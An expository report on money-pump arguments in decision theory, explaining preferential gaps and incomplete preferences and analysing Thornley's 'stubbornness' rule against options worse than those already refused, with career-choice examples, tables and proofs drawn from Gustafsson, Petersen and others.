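# Stubbornness as a defence against money pumps: refusing anything worse than an option already turned down

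## Money pumps and gaps in preference

A money pump is a series of offers that leads someone, through choices that each look acceptable, to pay for what they could have kept for free. Decision theorists, who study rational choice, treat exposure to a money pump as a sign that a pattern of preferences is defective, however reasonable each preference seems by itself. One proposed defence keeps the preferences but adds a rule never to choose an option strictly less preferred than one already turned down. The rule has no settled name in the literature, so this report calls it "stubbornness".

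The classic money pump exploits someone whose preferences run in a circle. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, gives the example of a candidate who has been offered a full professorship at $5,000. The dean has heard that the candidate would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000, because the pay is much higher, and swaps the contracts for a $20 bribe. The candidate then pays another $20 to become an associate professor at $5,500, which brings more prestige for slightly less money, and a third $20 to return to the full professorship for the same reason. The candidate now has the original contract but is $60 poorer, and the dean can offer the assistant professorship again. Gustafsson traces the example to Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, who published it in 1955 and credited it to Norman Dalkey.

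The bribes work because someone who strictly prefers one thing to another should be willing to give up something, perhaps a very small amount, to get it. What they give up need not be money. Gustafsson uses *souring* for a version of an option that is certainly worse in one respect the agent cares about and otherwise the same, and *sweetening* for a version that is certainly better in one such respect and otherwise the same. A souring of A is written A−, and a sweetening A+. The victim of a money pump ends up with a souring of an option they could have had.

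Gustafsson claims that in some possible situation an otherwise rational agent with cyclic preferences would pay for what it could have kept for free, while knowing in advance every offer it was going to face. He does not claim that people with these preferences will go broke, or that they are likely ever to meet such a dean. The foreknowledge matters because losing money to someone better informed need not be a sign of irrationality. To show that the preferences themselves are irrational, the argument uses a further principle. If a combination of preferences *forces* its owner to violate a requirement of rationality in even one possible situation, that combination is irrational in every situation, because being rational should not depend on the luck of never meeting an exploiter.

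In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz holds that agents with cyclic preferences are exploitable, but that this does not by itself show that their preferences are irrational. A defender of a suspect pattern of preference can therefore deny that the agent has to pay, or deny that paying shows irrationality. Stubbornness is an attempt to show that the agent does not have to pay.

### Decision trees and foresight

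An agent that knows the offers in advance can lay them out as a decision tree, which starts at the first choice, branches at each choice point and ends in final outcomes. A *plan* specifies what to choose at every choice point the agent could reach by following it. Following a plan yields a *prospect*, which is a probability distribution over final outcomes. The prospect is a single certain outcome if chance plays no part, but it can include several outcomes if the plan involves, say, a coin toss.

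The standard way to use such a tree is *backward induction*, which means predicting one's later choices first and treating those predictions as fixed when choosing now. Suppose the candidate knows that the dean will make three offers and stop. At the third, the candidate would pay to move from the associate post to the full professorship. Accepting the second offer therefore leads to the full professorship after paying three bribes, while refusing it means staying an assistant professor after paying one. The candidate prefers to stay, so would refuse. So accepting the first offer leads to the assistant post with no further trades, which the candidate prefers to the original contract even after paying $20. Foresight stops the pump because the candidate makes only this one ordinary purchase.

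Stubbornness does not stop every money pump. In *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) describe one in which the payment comes first. The candidate again starts with the full professorship. The dean first offers to take a small fee and leave the candidate in that post. If the candidate refuses, the dean offers the associate post in exchange for the full one, and if the candidate refuses that too, the assistant post. Accepting any offer ends the dealings.

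The reasoning runs backwards from the last choice, where the candidate would swap the full professorship for the assistant post. The middle choice is therefore effectively between the associate post and the assistant post, and the candidate would take the associate post. The first choice is then effectively between the full professorship less a small fee and the associate post. The candidate prefers the full professorship by more than the fee, and so pays it. Refusing all three offers would have kept the same job without the fee. Because the candidate accepts the first offer, the argument needs no assumption about how someone would behave after an irrational choice. Earlier pumps against agents with foresight were weak on this point.

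This second pump is *forcing*, meaning that rationality requires the agent, given its preferences, to take each step towards the loss. A pump is *non-forcing* when no step is irrational but at least one is optional. The distinction affects what a pump can prove, because the principle that condemns a set of preferences applies where those preferences force a violation, not where they merely allow one.

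### Indifference and preferential gaps

Gaps in preference are another suspect pattern, far more familiar than cycles. A person with such a gap compares two options, prefers neither, and does not regard them as equally good. Expected utility theory rules this out for rational agents, because it says they rank prospects as if by a utility function *u* on outcomes, so that X is at least as preferred as Y exactly when Σ *p*<sub>X</sub>(*o*)*u*(*o*) ≥ Σ *p*<sub>Y</sub>(*o*)*u*(*o*), where *p*<sub>X</sub>(*o*) is the probability of outcome *o* under X. For prospects with finitely many outcomes, the theory follows from four axioms: completeness (of any two prospects, at least one is at least as preferred as the other), transitivity (if X is at least as preferred as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as preferred as Z), independence (a preference between two prospects survives mixing each with the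 same third prospect in the same proportion) and continuity (if X is better than Y and Y better than Z, some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and some other mixture is worse).

This section concerns the completeness axiom. The economist Robert Aumann thought it perhaps the most questionable of the axioms, and *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) notes that his view has had many defenders. Gustafsson gives a money-pump argument for completeness that uses none of the other axioms, but his arguments for the other three all take completeness as a premise. If the money pump against incomplete preferences fails, those three arguments lose its support for that premise.

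The definitions all start from "at least as preferred as":

- An agent *strictly prefers* X to Y (X ≻ Y) when X is at least as preferred as Y but the reverse does not hold.
- An agent is *indifferent* between X and Y (X ∼ Y) when each is at least as preferred as the other.
- An agent has a *preferential gap* between X and Y (X ∥ Y) when neither is at least as preferred as the other.

Preferences with at least one gap are *incomplete*.

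Indifference and a preferential gap differ by definition, but they can look identical in behaviour, because in both cases the agent may choose either option. Gustafsson points out that one could take preferences that satisfy expected utility theory, relabel every indifference as a gap, and get an agent no more exploitable than before. Telling the two apart requires a practical test, and the usual one is sweetening.

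Someone who cares only about money is indifferent between two pots that each hold ten one-dollar bills, and one more dollar in either pot settles the choice. By contrast, a person might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and the return of a long-lost wedding album, and still have none when a dollar is added to the egg, even though they prefer the egg with the dollar to the egg alone. This is a gap in preference, which can persist when one option is made slightly better (sweetened) or worse (soured), whereas any such change ends indifference. A gap need not survive every change, since a large enough sum added to the egg might settle the choice.

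The test can indicate a gap where none exists. In an example adapted from Gustafsson, a coffee drinker cares only about taste and likes coffee sweet, but cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, though three tastes better than one. The drinker is indifferent between a cup with one lump and a cup with two. If the first cup is raised to three lumps, the drinker prefers it to the original but is still indifferent between it and the cup with two. The sweetening fails to settle the choice because the drinker's indifference is not transitive, even though there is no gap in their preferences. The test therefore detects gaps only if preferences are assumed to meet certain conditions of rationality, and van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) work out exactly which ones in *Small amendment arguments*.

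Gustafsson defines a gap as insensitive to some sourings, so if every souring would break an apparent gap, he treats it as indifference. He then assumes that the insensitivity applies to both options. If X and Y are so hard to compare that the gap remains when one of them is made slightly worse, it should also remain under some slight worsening of the other. This assumption is substantial, but an agent that weighs its options in the following way easily satisfies it.

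### Two careers and two weightings

Suppose an agent is choosing between careers and cares about two things, how much it would love the work and how much money it would earn. Each career gets a score for both, written (love, money). The agent has no exact rate of exchange between love and money. It uses two weightings, one that gives love 0.6 and money 0.4 and one that reverses these, and it prefers one career to another only if that career scores higher under both. This is a simple example of the approach that *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* describes as the dominant tradition, which represents incomplete preferences by a set of utility functions instead of a single one.

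Let A be a lucrative career with nothing in it for the agent to love, B an unpaid career the agent would love, and C a career with some pay and some things to love. The other four options are small variations on A and B.

| Career | (love, money) | Score with love 0.6, money 0.4 | Score with love 0.4, money 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A+ | (0, 11) | 4.4 | 6.6 |
| A | (0, 10) | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| A− | (0, 9) | 3.6 | 5.4 |
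| A−− | (0, 8) | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| B | (10, 0) | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| B− | (9, 0) | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| C | (5, 5) | 5.0 | 5.0 |

A beats A− under both weightings, by 4.0 to 3.6 when love counts for more and by 6.0 to 5.4 when money does, so the agent strictly prefers A to A−. The weightings disagree about A and B, which leaves a gap in the agent's preferences. B wins 6.0 to 4.0 under the first weighting, and A wins 6.0 to 4.0 under the second. The gap remains if A loses a point of money (A−), if A gains one (A+), or if B is made slightly worse (B−). B beats A− by 6.0 to 3.6 under the first weighting but loses to it by 5.4 to 4.0 under the second. B also beats A+ by 6.0 to 4.4 and loses to it by 6.6 to 4.0, while B− beats A by 5.4 to 4.0 and loses to it by 6.0 to 3.6.

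If a career has a love score of zero, the agent prefers it to B when its money score is above 15 and prefers B when that score is below 6⅔. Between those limits there is a gap, where the agent has no preference. There is also a gap between C and each of A, B and A−, but the agent prefers C to A−− because C scores higher under both weightings, by 5.0 to 3.2 and by 5.0 to 4.8. The agent is rarely indifferent, because two careers tie under both weightings only if they have the same love score and the same money score.

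This agent is not obviously foolish. It never prefers a career that is worse in both respects, its strict preferences are transitive and contain no cycles, and its gaps come from a modest uncertainty about how much love is worth in money. These gaps are possible even if preferences are nothing more than dispositions to choose. An agent made to choose between A and B has to pick one, but picking A on a given day does not show that it prefers A or is indifferent. If it would also pick B over A+ on another day, while always taking A+ over A, a gap is the natural description.

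### Swapping away and swapping back

Chang's *Introduction* to a 1997 collection on incommensurable values describes a money pump that exploits such gaps. Someone is about to drink hot, freshly brewed tea when a second person offers to swap it for coffee. The coffee and the tea are incomparable in taste, so the swap seems justified. Before the drinker takes a sip, the second person offers to swap the coffee for tea that is not quite so hot or fresh. These two are also incomparable, so this swap seems justified too. The drinker ends up with tea that the drinker considers worse than the original.

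Gustafsson reduces the case to a decision tree with two choice points and calls it the Single-Souring Money Pump. With careers as the options, the agent starts with A. At the first choice point, it can keep A and face no further choice, or swap A for B. If it swaps, it can then keep B or swap B for A− at the second choice point. The agent knows the whole tree from the start.

The agent has three possible plans: keep A, swap once and keep B, or swap twice and end with A−. It strictly prefers A to A−. At the second choice point, the agent has a preference gap between B and A−, so neither is an irrational choice. At the first, backward induction is little help because it requires a prediction of the later choice, which the agent's preferences leave open. The first swap might lead to B, and the agent does not prefer A to B. If neither swap is irrational, the agent can make both without acting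 irrationally, and it then loses some money for nothing.

The agent does not have to make both swaps, unlike the candidate who pays the dean at once. It could keep A, or take B and keep that, without going against any of its preferences, so the pump is non-forcing. If it tosses a fair coin whenever its preferences leave a choice open, it keeps A half the time, ends with B a quarter of the time and ends with A− a quarter of the time. Gustafsson grants that this makes the pump a poor scheme for an exploiter, who may only end up trading B for A. But he does not think this excuses the agent, since someone who takes both swaps has still knowingly paid for what was free. He thinks a careful agent would refuse the first swap, and he designs further pumps for careful agents.

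The loss can exceed one point of money. If an exploiter worsens both kinds of career in turn, the agent in the example could move from (0, 10) to (7, 0), then to (0, 5), (4, 0) and (0, 3). It has a preference gap at each of these four swaps. The first, for instance, trades scores of 4.0 and 6.0 for scores of 4.2 and 2.8, and the last trades 2.4 and 1.6 for 1.2 and 1.8. The agent would have lost seven of its ten points of money and gained no love, without ever accepting something it liked less than what it held. Chang warns that this kind of slide, repeated often enough, would leave people with lives barely worth living.

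Chang directs the warning at philosophers who think a choice between incomparable options can be justified. Chang says they need a "well-motivated, non-ad-hoc account" of how practical reason keeps agents from becoming "merit pumps". Stubbornness is a candidate for that account. Under it, an agent that has turned down A may still take B and keep it, but may not then trade B for A−.

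## What the rule says and what counts as turning an option down

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed the rule in February 2023 as a reply to money-pump arguments for completeness. In *There are no coherence theorems*, he states it as a policy that an agent could follow in every decision: "if I previously turned down some option X ..."

Thornley did not name the policy. In a later comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, a 2023 post by John Wentworth and David Lorell, he defended a broader rule that implies it. For want of a better name, he called this rule "Caprice", after a similar rule of Brian Weatherson's for agents with several probability functions. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) calls a related rule Dynamic Strong Maximality.

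To state the policy exactly, let *T* be the set of options the agent has turned down so far. Then:

X is barred if and only if Y ≻ X for some Y in *T*.

*T* starts empty, so nothing is barred at first. Each time the agent chooses, the options it passes over go into *T*, and at the next choice it must pick an option that is not barred. It chooses among the permitted options as it would without the rule, by its preferences where they settle the matter and however it likes where they do not.

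The rule bars an option only if the agent strictly prefers something in *T* to it. If *T* contains just A, the lucrative career at (0, 10), the agent may still take B or C, because it has a gap between each of them and A. It may also take any career it regards as exactly as good as A, or go back to A itself, since nothing is strictly preferred to itself. It may not take a career that scores both below 4.0 when love counts for more and below 6.0 when money counts for more. That excludes A− and any unpaid career with a love score under 6⅔. The long sequence of swaps from (0, 10) to (0, 3) therefore stops after the first, because an agent that has given up (0, 10) for (7, 0) cannot accept (0, 5).

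*T* can grow long, but an agent whose strict preferences are transitive does not have to remember all of it. Once the agent has turned down A, it can forget that it also turned down A−, because anything worse than A− is also worse than A and so is already barred.

In his comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley restated the policy in terms of the options an agent settles on, rather than the options it chooses. The newer wording is better because an agent that has given up A might hold A− for a moment on the way to B, and it loses nothing by doing so if it ends up with B.

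### Outcomes and plans

The definition still leaves unclear when an option enters *T*. In the proof that accompanies the policy, Thornley compares later outcomes with "some option available at node 1" (the first choice point). An option can be available at a choice point without being on offer there, if the agent can reach it only by making further choices. This distinction makes no difference in the Single-Souring Money Pump, because the agent holds A at the first choice point and can keep it. A is therefore both available and on offer, and an agent that swaps it for B has turned it down in any sense.

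In other trees it does make a difference, and there are two ways to read the rule:

- On the *outcome reading*, an option counts as turned down only if the agent could have taken it directly at a choice it has already faced. A holding that the agent gave up counts too.
- On the *plan reading*, the rule applies to whole plans. The agent may not follow a plan if it strictly prefers the prospect of some other plan that is available now or was available earlier.

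Gustafsson calls a plan available at a choice point if the agent can intentionally follow it from there, and he stipulates that every plan in his money pumps is available. On the plan reading, the agent therefore could have had A whenever some series of choices, however long, would have led to it.

The two readings give different results in the Dual-Souring Money Pump, which Gustafsson takes from a 1988 paper by Peter Hammond. The agent first picks one of two branches, then chooses between the options on that branch. One branch offers A− or B, and the other offers A or B−.

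Suppose two recruitment agencies each have two careers to fill, and an agent that signs with one cannot go to the other. The northern agency offers A−, at (0, 9), and B, at (10, 0). The southern agency offers A, at (0, 10), and B−, at (9, 0). The agent knows all of this before it signs. It has a preferential gap between the two careers at each agency, so its preferences allow it to take A− from the northern agency when it could have had A from the southern one, or B− from the southern agency when it could have had B from the northern one. An agent that tossed a fair coin at every choice would end up with A− or B− half the time.

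The outcome reading does not prevent this. When the agent chose between the agencies, it could not take any career on the spot, so *T* is still empty when the agent enters the northern office, and the rule does not bar A−.

On the plan reading, the agent starts with four plans, which lead to A−, B, A and B−. It strictly prefers A to A− and B to B−, so the rule bars the plans that lead to A− and B−. The agent can still sign with either agency, but it must then take B if it signs with the northern one and A if it signs with the southern one.

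| Agency | Careers on offer | Barred on the outcome reading | Barred on the plan reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern | A−, B | Nothing | A− |
| Southern | A, B− | Nothing | B− |

The outcome reading does somewhat better if the agent already has career A at the start. Suppose it must resign from A before signing with the northern agency, while the southern agency will let it stay in A or move to B−. An agent that signs with the northern agency has given up A, so the rule bars A−. But an agent that signs with the southern agency can still take B−, because it never held B and was never offered B directly. It is odd for the agent's protection to depend on which career it had at the start when the tree and the four outcomes are the same as before.

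In Gustafsson's Three-Way Money Pump, which he builds for cyclic preferences, the agent also can't choose the better option directly. An agent that ends with A− could have had A only by taking a different branch at the start and then keeping A at the end of that branch.

How much this counts against the outcome reading depends on what the rule is for. Gustafsson thinks the Dual-Souring Money Pump, like the single-souring one, is a poor way to exploit anyone. He also denies that choosing a soured option when one could have had the original is always a sign of irrationality. If it were, he argues, some infinite series of trades would show that clearly rational preferences are irrational. He instead condemns paying for something one could have kept by walking away from every offer. Someone who wants only to avoid such payments might be content with the outcome reading.

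Thornley has the stronger aim of protecting the agent from every *dominated* strategy, meaning one that is worse than some other available strategy in a respect the agent cares about and better in none. Leaving the northern agency with A− is dominated, since the agent could have gone south and taken A. He also claims that his policy makes an agent immune to all possible money pumps for completeness. That claim is false on the outcome reading if the Dual-Souring Money Pump counts as one, so his argument requires the plan reading.

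The plan reading is the less natural reading of his words, since few people would say they had turned down a job at an agency they never visited. It also requires the agent to know what was available on the branches it did not take, whereas the outcome reading requires only a record of offers. An agent that signed with the northern agency without knowing what the southern one had could hardly have intended to go south for A.

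### Preferences then and now

Thornley's wording also leaves open which preferences determine whether an option is worse than one already refused. They could be the preferences the agent had when it refused or the ones it has now.

Suppose the agent turned down C, at (5, 5), in order to take B, and someone now offers it A−−, at (0, 8). When it refused C, it strictly preferred C to A−−, which scored lower under both weightings. It has since come to think that money might matter more than it had thought, and its second weighting now gives love 0.3 and money 0.7. Under that weighting, C still scores 5.0 but A−− scores 5.6. The first weighting still favours C, so the strict preference has become a gap. The rule bars A−− if it is based on the agent's preferences at the time of refusal, but allows it if it is based on the agent's present preferences.

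The policy's wording suggests using the agent's present preferences, because it puts the turning down in the past tense and the dispreferring in the present. This is weak evidence, because Thornley wrote the policy for cases in which preferences do not change. Gustafsson holds the agent's preferences constant throughout each of his money pumps, and Petersen explicitly requires stable preferences in his framework. The two versions of the rule give different results only when the agent's tastes or beliefs change between the refusal and the later choice.

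### Plans, trades and going back

Stubbornness resembles an older and better-known defence against money pumps, *resolute choice*, which Edward McClennen introduced in 1990. A resolute agent acts on a plan it has adopted, even where it would have chosen differently without the plan. As Petersen describes it, the agent first picks its favourite course through the decision tree, assuming it will carry that course out, and then does so even if this later means choosing against its preferences.

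Gustafsson finds six versions of resolute choice in the literature and rejects them all as replies to money-pump arguments. They differ over how a plan is supposed to bind the agent. In the Counter-Preferential Approach, the agent follows its plan while preferring not to. In the Revision Approach, adopting the plan changes the agent's preferences so that it prefers to follow the plan at every later choice. The Conservative Approach is the closest to stubbornness. Gustafsson raises it when discussing an agent that is certain to follow some tie-breaking rule when it prefers neither option, and the suggestion that breaking such a rule would be irrational.

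Stubbornness rules out certain options but, unlike resoluteness, doesn't bind an agent to one plan. Suppose the second choice in the Single-Souring Money Pump includes C as well as B and A−. A resolute agent that planned to swap A for B and then keep B has to keep it. A stubborn agent that made the same swap may keep B or move to C, and it may have swapped without knowing what it would do next. The same difference holds on the plan reading. The agent choosing between agencies might intend to go south for A, then change its mind at the last moment and go north for B. Stubbornness permits this because neither plan is worse than any other available plan.

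Another related rule, which Gustafsson calls *self-regulation* and credits to Arif Ahmed, also has the agent judge plans by comparing their prospects. The agent must avoid, if it can, any step that might lead through permitted choices to a prospect it would not have picked from the full list at the start. In the original Single-Souring Money Pump, self-regulation therefore forbids the first swap, since A− might follow, whereas stubbornness permits the first swap and forbids the second.

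Other policies are easy to confuse with stubbornness because they also involve refusing something and continuing to refuse it. Suppose the agent has traded career A for career B, and someone offers to exchange B for one of four other careers. The agent has a preferential gap between B and each of the four, so its preferences alone would let it accept any of them.

| Policy | A− | A | A+ | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
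| Stubbornness | Refuse | May accept | May accept | May accept |
| Resolute choice, with the plan of swapping once and keeping B | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Refusing all further trades | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Never taking back an option once turned down | May accept | Refuse | May accept | May accept |

Refusing all further trades stops a money pump, and Frederic Schick suggested in 1986 that someone who notices what is happening to them can do this. But the policy rules out good trades as well as bad ones. An agent that followed it from the start would keep A even if someone offered it A+ for nothing. Status quo maintenance is less extreme because it lets the agent trade for something it strictly prefers, but it also rules out the swap from A to B.

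Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, raises a different doubt about any defence that only keeps a person with cyclic preferences from being exploited. Whatever such a person holds, they would pay to swap it for something else. Levy argues that this instability is what makes them irrational and that the money pump is only a symptom of it. An agent with gaps but no cycles does not have this problem. It can hold B without strictly preferring any of the four careers it could swap B for.

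A policy of never going back on a decision can be read in two ways, and it fails on both. If it means never taking an option one has already turned down, it forbids a harmless return to A but permits the damaging move to A−, which the agent never turned down because nobody had offered it before. If it means never returning to a lucrative career after leaving one, it forbids A−, but it also forbids A+, which the agent prefers to the career it gave up.

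## Why the rule protects an agent with incomplete preferences

In the Single-Souring Money Pump, the rule bars nothing at the first choice, so the agent may keep A or swap it for B. If it swaps, A goes into *T*, the set of options it has turned down. The rule then bars A− at the second choice, and the agent keeps B.

Under this rule, an agent that tosses a fair coin whenever a choice is open ends with A half the time, B half the time, and never A−. When the agent keeps B, it doesn't turn down anything it prefers, because it has a preferential gap between B and A−.

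Planning ahead does not give the same protection. Gustafsson describes *naive choice*, in which the agent picks a plan with an acceptable prospect from those still available and starts on it, without considering whether it will later depart from it. A naive agent sees at the start that A− is worse than A, so it sets out for A or B. Once it has swapped A for B, no available plan leads to A, so it compares only B and A− and may take A−. Gustafsson makes this point about an agent with cyclic preferences, but it applies equally to one with preferential gaps. A stubborn agent avoids the loss because it still compares its options with A after giving A up.

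### Thornley's proof

Thornley claims that the rule makes the agent immune to money pumps for completeness and never requires it to choose against a preference. The immunity is almost true by definition, since the rule, on the plan reading, forbids the agent from ending up with anything strictly worse than an option it could have had. It is harder to show that the agent can always obey the rule without ever passing up something it prefers.

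Thornley makes three assumptions:

- The agent's strict preferences are transitive.
- The agent knows in advance what trades it will be offered.
- The agent is capable of backward induction.

His proof concerns a tree with two choice points. Call the two options at the second choice point X and Z.

1. The agent knows that moving on leads to X or Z. If both were strictly worse than something it could have at the first choice point, it would not move on. So if it does move on, at least one of X and Z is not strictly worse than anything available at the first choice point.
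2. The rule does not bar that option, so the agent can obey the rule at the second choice point.
3. Suppose that obeying the rule meant acting against a preference. The rule would then have to bar one option, say X, and leave the agent with Z, even though the agent strictly prefers X to Z.
4. The rule bars X only if the agent strictly prefers some earlier option Y to X. Since it also strictly prefers X to Z, transitivity means that it strictly prefers Y to Z.
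5. X and Z are then both strictly worse than Y, which contradicts step 1. So the rule cannot require the agent to act against a preference.

Foresight matters in step 1. Suppose the agent holds job A and could resign to join an agency whose only vacancies are A− and A−−. If it did not look ahead, it might resign and then find that the rule barred it from both jobs. Looking ahead lets it see that both are worse than A, so it stays where it is.

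Step 1 is less secure when there are several earlier options. Suppose the agent can take A, take B, or move on to a choice between A− and B−. A− is worse than A and B− is worse than B, but neither A nor B is better than both later options. The agent has a gap between A− and B−, so it cannot predict which it would choose. If it treats that choice as a coin toss and averages the scores, moving on is worth 4.5 under both weightings. A is worth only 4.0 when love counts for more, and B is worth only 4.0 when money does, so the agent does not strictly prefer either to moving on. But if it moves on, the rule bars both A− and B−.

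The agent can avoid this by judging complete plans instead of single moves. Moving on to take A− is worse than taking A now, and moving on to take B− is worse than taking B now. Applied to plans, the rule bars both ways of moving on, so the agent takes A or B.

Gaps in an agent's preferences cause a more general problem for backward induction, because they leave it with no predicted choice to work back from. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen uses a repair that Rabinowicz proposed in 1995. The agent splits the decision problem into versions that each assume a different choice wherever its preferences leave the matter open. It then solves each version and compares the solutions. Petersen shows that this procedure alone does not always prevent avoidable losses, because backward induction compares options only locally. In trees without chance events, it does prevent them if the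 agent also follows Dynamic Strong Maximality, a rule of Petersen's related to stubbornness.

Thornley notes that his proof extends easily to trees with more outcomes. On the plan reading, one way to extend it is to start from any plan and repeatedly switch to another that the agent strictly prefers to the current one. By transitivity, this search can never return to an earlier plan, since the agent would then strictly prefer that plan to itself. The agent has finitely many plans, so the search must stop at a plan to which the agent strictly prefers no other.

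Suppose the agent sets out on such a plan. If the tree has no surprises or chance events, every plan available later was already available at the start as part of a longer plan. So the agent never strictly prefers any plan that is or was available to the one it is following, and the rule always permits it to continue. It may also switch to another plan that passes the same test. Either way, it ends with an outcome that is not strictly worse than any it could have had.

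Petersen proves a similar result for Dynamic Strong Maximality without assuming transitivity. The proof requires only that no strict preference is part of a loop in which each option is at least as preferred as the next. An agent that meets this condition and follows the rule can choose naively, forming a new plan at every choice point, because the plans it accepts at the start stay acceptable and it never later accepts a plan it would have rejected at the start.

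### Why the rule never excludes a better option

Step 4 of Thornley's proof works for any number of choices and any set *T* of refused options. Whenever the rule bars an option, it also bars everything worse. If the rule bars X, the agent strictly prefers some Y in *T* to X. If the agent also strictly prefers X to Z, transitivity gives Y ≻ Z, so the rule bars Z too.

In the careers example, the rule forbids an agent that has turned down A from taking any career that scores below A under both weightings, and anything worse than such a career scores even lower.

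An option the rule permits is therefore never strictly worse than one it bars, because otherwise the rule would bar it too. Suppose U is a best permitted option, meaning that the agent strictly prefers no other permitted option to it. The agent strictly prefers no barred option to U either, so U is a best option overall. The agent can thus ignore the barred options and choose from the rest by its preferences without passing up anything better.

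Suppose the agent has turned down A and must now choose between B, C, A− and A−−. Its preferences rule out only A−−, which is worse than both A− and C. It may choose any of B, C and A−, because there is a preferential gap between each pair. The rule bars A− and A−−, since both are worse than A, and leaves B and C. The agent doesn't strictly prefer A− or A−− to either of these, so the rule removes A−, which its preferences allowed, without overriding any preference.

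This argument requires strict preference, but not indifference, to be transitive. The coffee drinker who cannot taste a difference of one lump could trade three lumps for two and then two for one without going against any preference, and end up with a worse cup. Stubbornness blocks the second trade because one lump is worse than the three the drinker has already given up. If strict preference is not transitive, for example because it runs in a circle, the rule can bar X while permitting something worse than X.

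The argument also assumes that the rule permits at least one option. Thornley uses foresight to guarantee this, but in many ordinary cases the agent does not need foresight.

### Offers that come as a surprise

Suppose that at every offer the agent can say no and keep what it holds. It does not know what offers are coming or when they will stop. It can still follow the rule, and the following holds however many offers it receives:

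**The agent never strictly prefers anything it has turned down to what it now holds.**

The proof is by induction. Let *h*<sub>n</sub> be what the agent holds after *n* offers, and let *T*<sub>n</sub> be the set of options it has turned down by then, including holdings it has given up.

1. Before the first offer, *T*<sub>0</sub> is empty, so the claim is true.
2. Suppose the claim is true after *n* offers. The agent then strictly prefers nothing in *T*<sub>n</sub> to *h*<sub>n</sub>, so the rule permits it to keep *h*<sub>n</sub>. At the next offer it therefore has at least one permitted option.
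3. The agent chooses a best permitted option, which becomes *h*<sub>n+1</sub>. It strictly prefers nothing in *T*<sub>n</sub> to this option, because the rule permits it. It strictly prefers nothing else now on offer, because a best permitted option is a best option overall.
4. The new set *T*<sub>n+1</sub> contains only the members of *T*<sub>n</sub> and the options the agent has just passed over. The agent strictly prefers none of these to *h*<sub>n+1</sub>, so the claim is true after *n* + 1 offers.

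The proof uses transitivity and assumes that the agent's preferences stay fixed. It doesn't use backward induction or advance knowledge. Except for having to remember what it has refused, the agent can be *myopic*, Gustafsson's term for an agent that assesses each choice as if it were the only one it would ever make.

The table shows an agent that starts with A and receives five unexpected offers. The agent has a preferential gap between each offer and what it holds at the time, and it accepts every offer the rule allows.

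| Offer | Holding before | Already turned down | Does the rule permit the swap? | Holding after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | A | Nothing | Yes | B |
| A− | B | A | No, because A is better | B |
| C | B | A, A− | Yes | C |
| B− | C | A, A−, B | No, because B is better | C |
| A+ | C | A, A−, B, B− | Yes | A+ |

Without the rule, an agent that accepted all five offers would hold A− after the second and B− after the fourth. If the offers stopped at either point, it would be left with a worse version of something it had given up. A stubborn agent never ends up in that position, no matter when the offers stop.

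The result rules out the loss that Gustafsson condemns, which is paying for something one could have kept by walking away. The agent's original holding is either still in its possession or in *T*, so the agent never ends up with anything strictly worse than what it started with. The rule also never blocks an offer that the agent strictly prefers to its current holding. If the rule barred such an offer X because it was worse than a refused option Y, then by transitivity the agent would strictly prefer Y to its holding, which the proof shows is impossible.

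An agent with transitive preferences needs no memory to be safe from a series of swaps in which it strictly prefers each new holding to the last, because it will prefer its final holding to its first. Petersen makes a similar point about myopic agents. Memory matters for swaps across a preferential gap, where the agent could lose a little each time without noticing.

The guarantee covers only options the agent has held or been offered, so the agent may still miss a gain it would have been offered if it had chosen differently. The guarantee also holds only if the agent can keep what it has, which people cannot always do, since employers close and offers expire.

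### When the rule bars every option

Suppose the agent gives up A for B and then B for C, as the rule permits. The firm that employs the agent in C then closes without warning, and the only vacancies left are A− and B−. The rule bars both, because the agent gave up A, which it strictly prefers to A−, and B, which it strictly prefers to B−.

The rule also bars refusing both vacancies. Unemployment would presumably give the agent neither love nor money, and (0, 0) is worse than everything it has turned down, leaving the agent with no permitted option. The simplest fix is to suspend the rule whenever it bars every option. The agent would then follow its preferences, which permit either vacancy but not unemployment. This fix is an addition to Thornley's policy, which has no clause for such cases.

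Petersen considers a similar problem, in which the agent reaches what it thought was the end of the tree and finds more choices. In some of these cases, none of the remaining options would have been acceptable if the agent had known the whole tree from the start. Petersen extends Dynamic Strong Maximality to growing trees by ignoring new options on branches that the agent can no longer reach, since counting them would sometimes leave it with no permitted choice. Informally, under the extended rule, the agent never picks something if it *knew* it could have had something better. The extension would not help the agent whose firm closed, because it knew about A and B when it gave them up.

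Thornley replies that losses of this kind need not reveal any defect in the agent's preferences. The agent may lose because it does not know what trades it will be offered, or because it cannot reason backwards from them. Gustafsson requires foreknowledge for the same reason. An exploiter who secretly planned to close the firm could lure the agent out of A and B and then sell it A−, but the scheme would depend on information the agent lacked.

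Complete preferences would not have reliably saved the agent, which supports this reply, because they would not have told it which firm was going to close. Suppose its exchange rate were exact, with love and money each counting for 0.5. A, B and C would all score 5.0, so the agent would be indifferent among them. It could make the same two swaps, lose C in the same way, and have to choose between A− and B−, which score 4.5 each. An agent that strictly preferred C to both A and B would have even more reason to move to C. A strict preference for A over the other two would have kept the agent in A, but would have hurt it if A had been the job about to disappear.

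Petersen reaches the same verdict about a case of missed gain. An agent can take A at once or choose a path that it believes leads only to B but that actually leads to a choice between B and A+. If it takes A and later learns about A+, it will regret its choice. An agent with complete preferences could regret the same choice if it were indifferent between A and B.

In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley compares an agent that misses a gain it did not know about to someone who doesn't buy a lottery ticket that would have won. He argues that because the agent is unaware of the loss, the loss puts no pressure on it to change its preferences. This argument is weaker when the agent later finds out, as it does when its firm closes. Even then, the discovery gives it a reason to check an employer's finances before accepting a job, but no obvious reason to decide exactly how much money love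 is worth.

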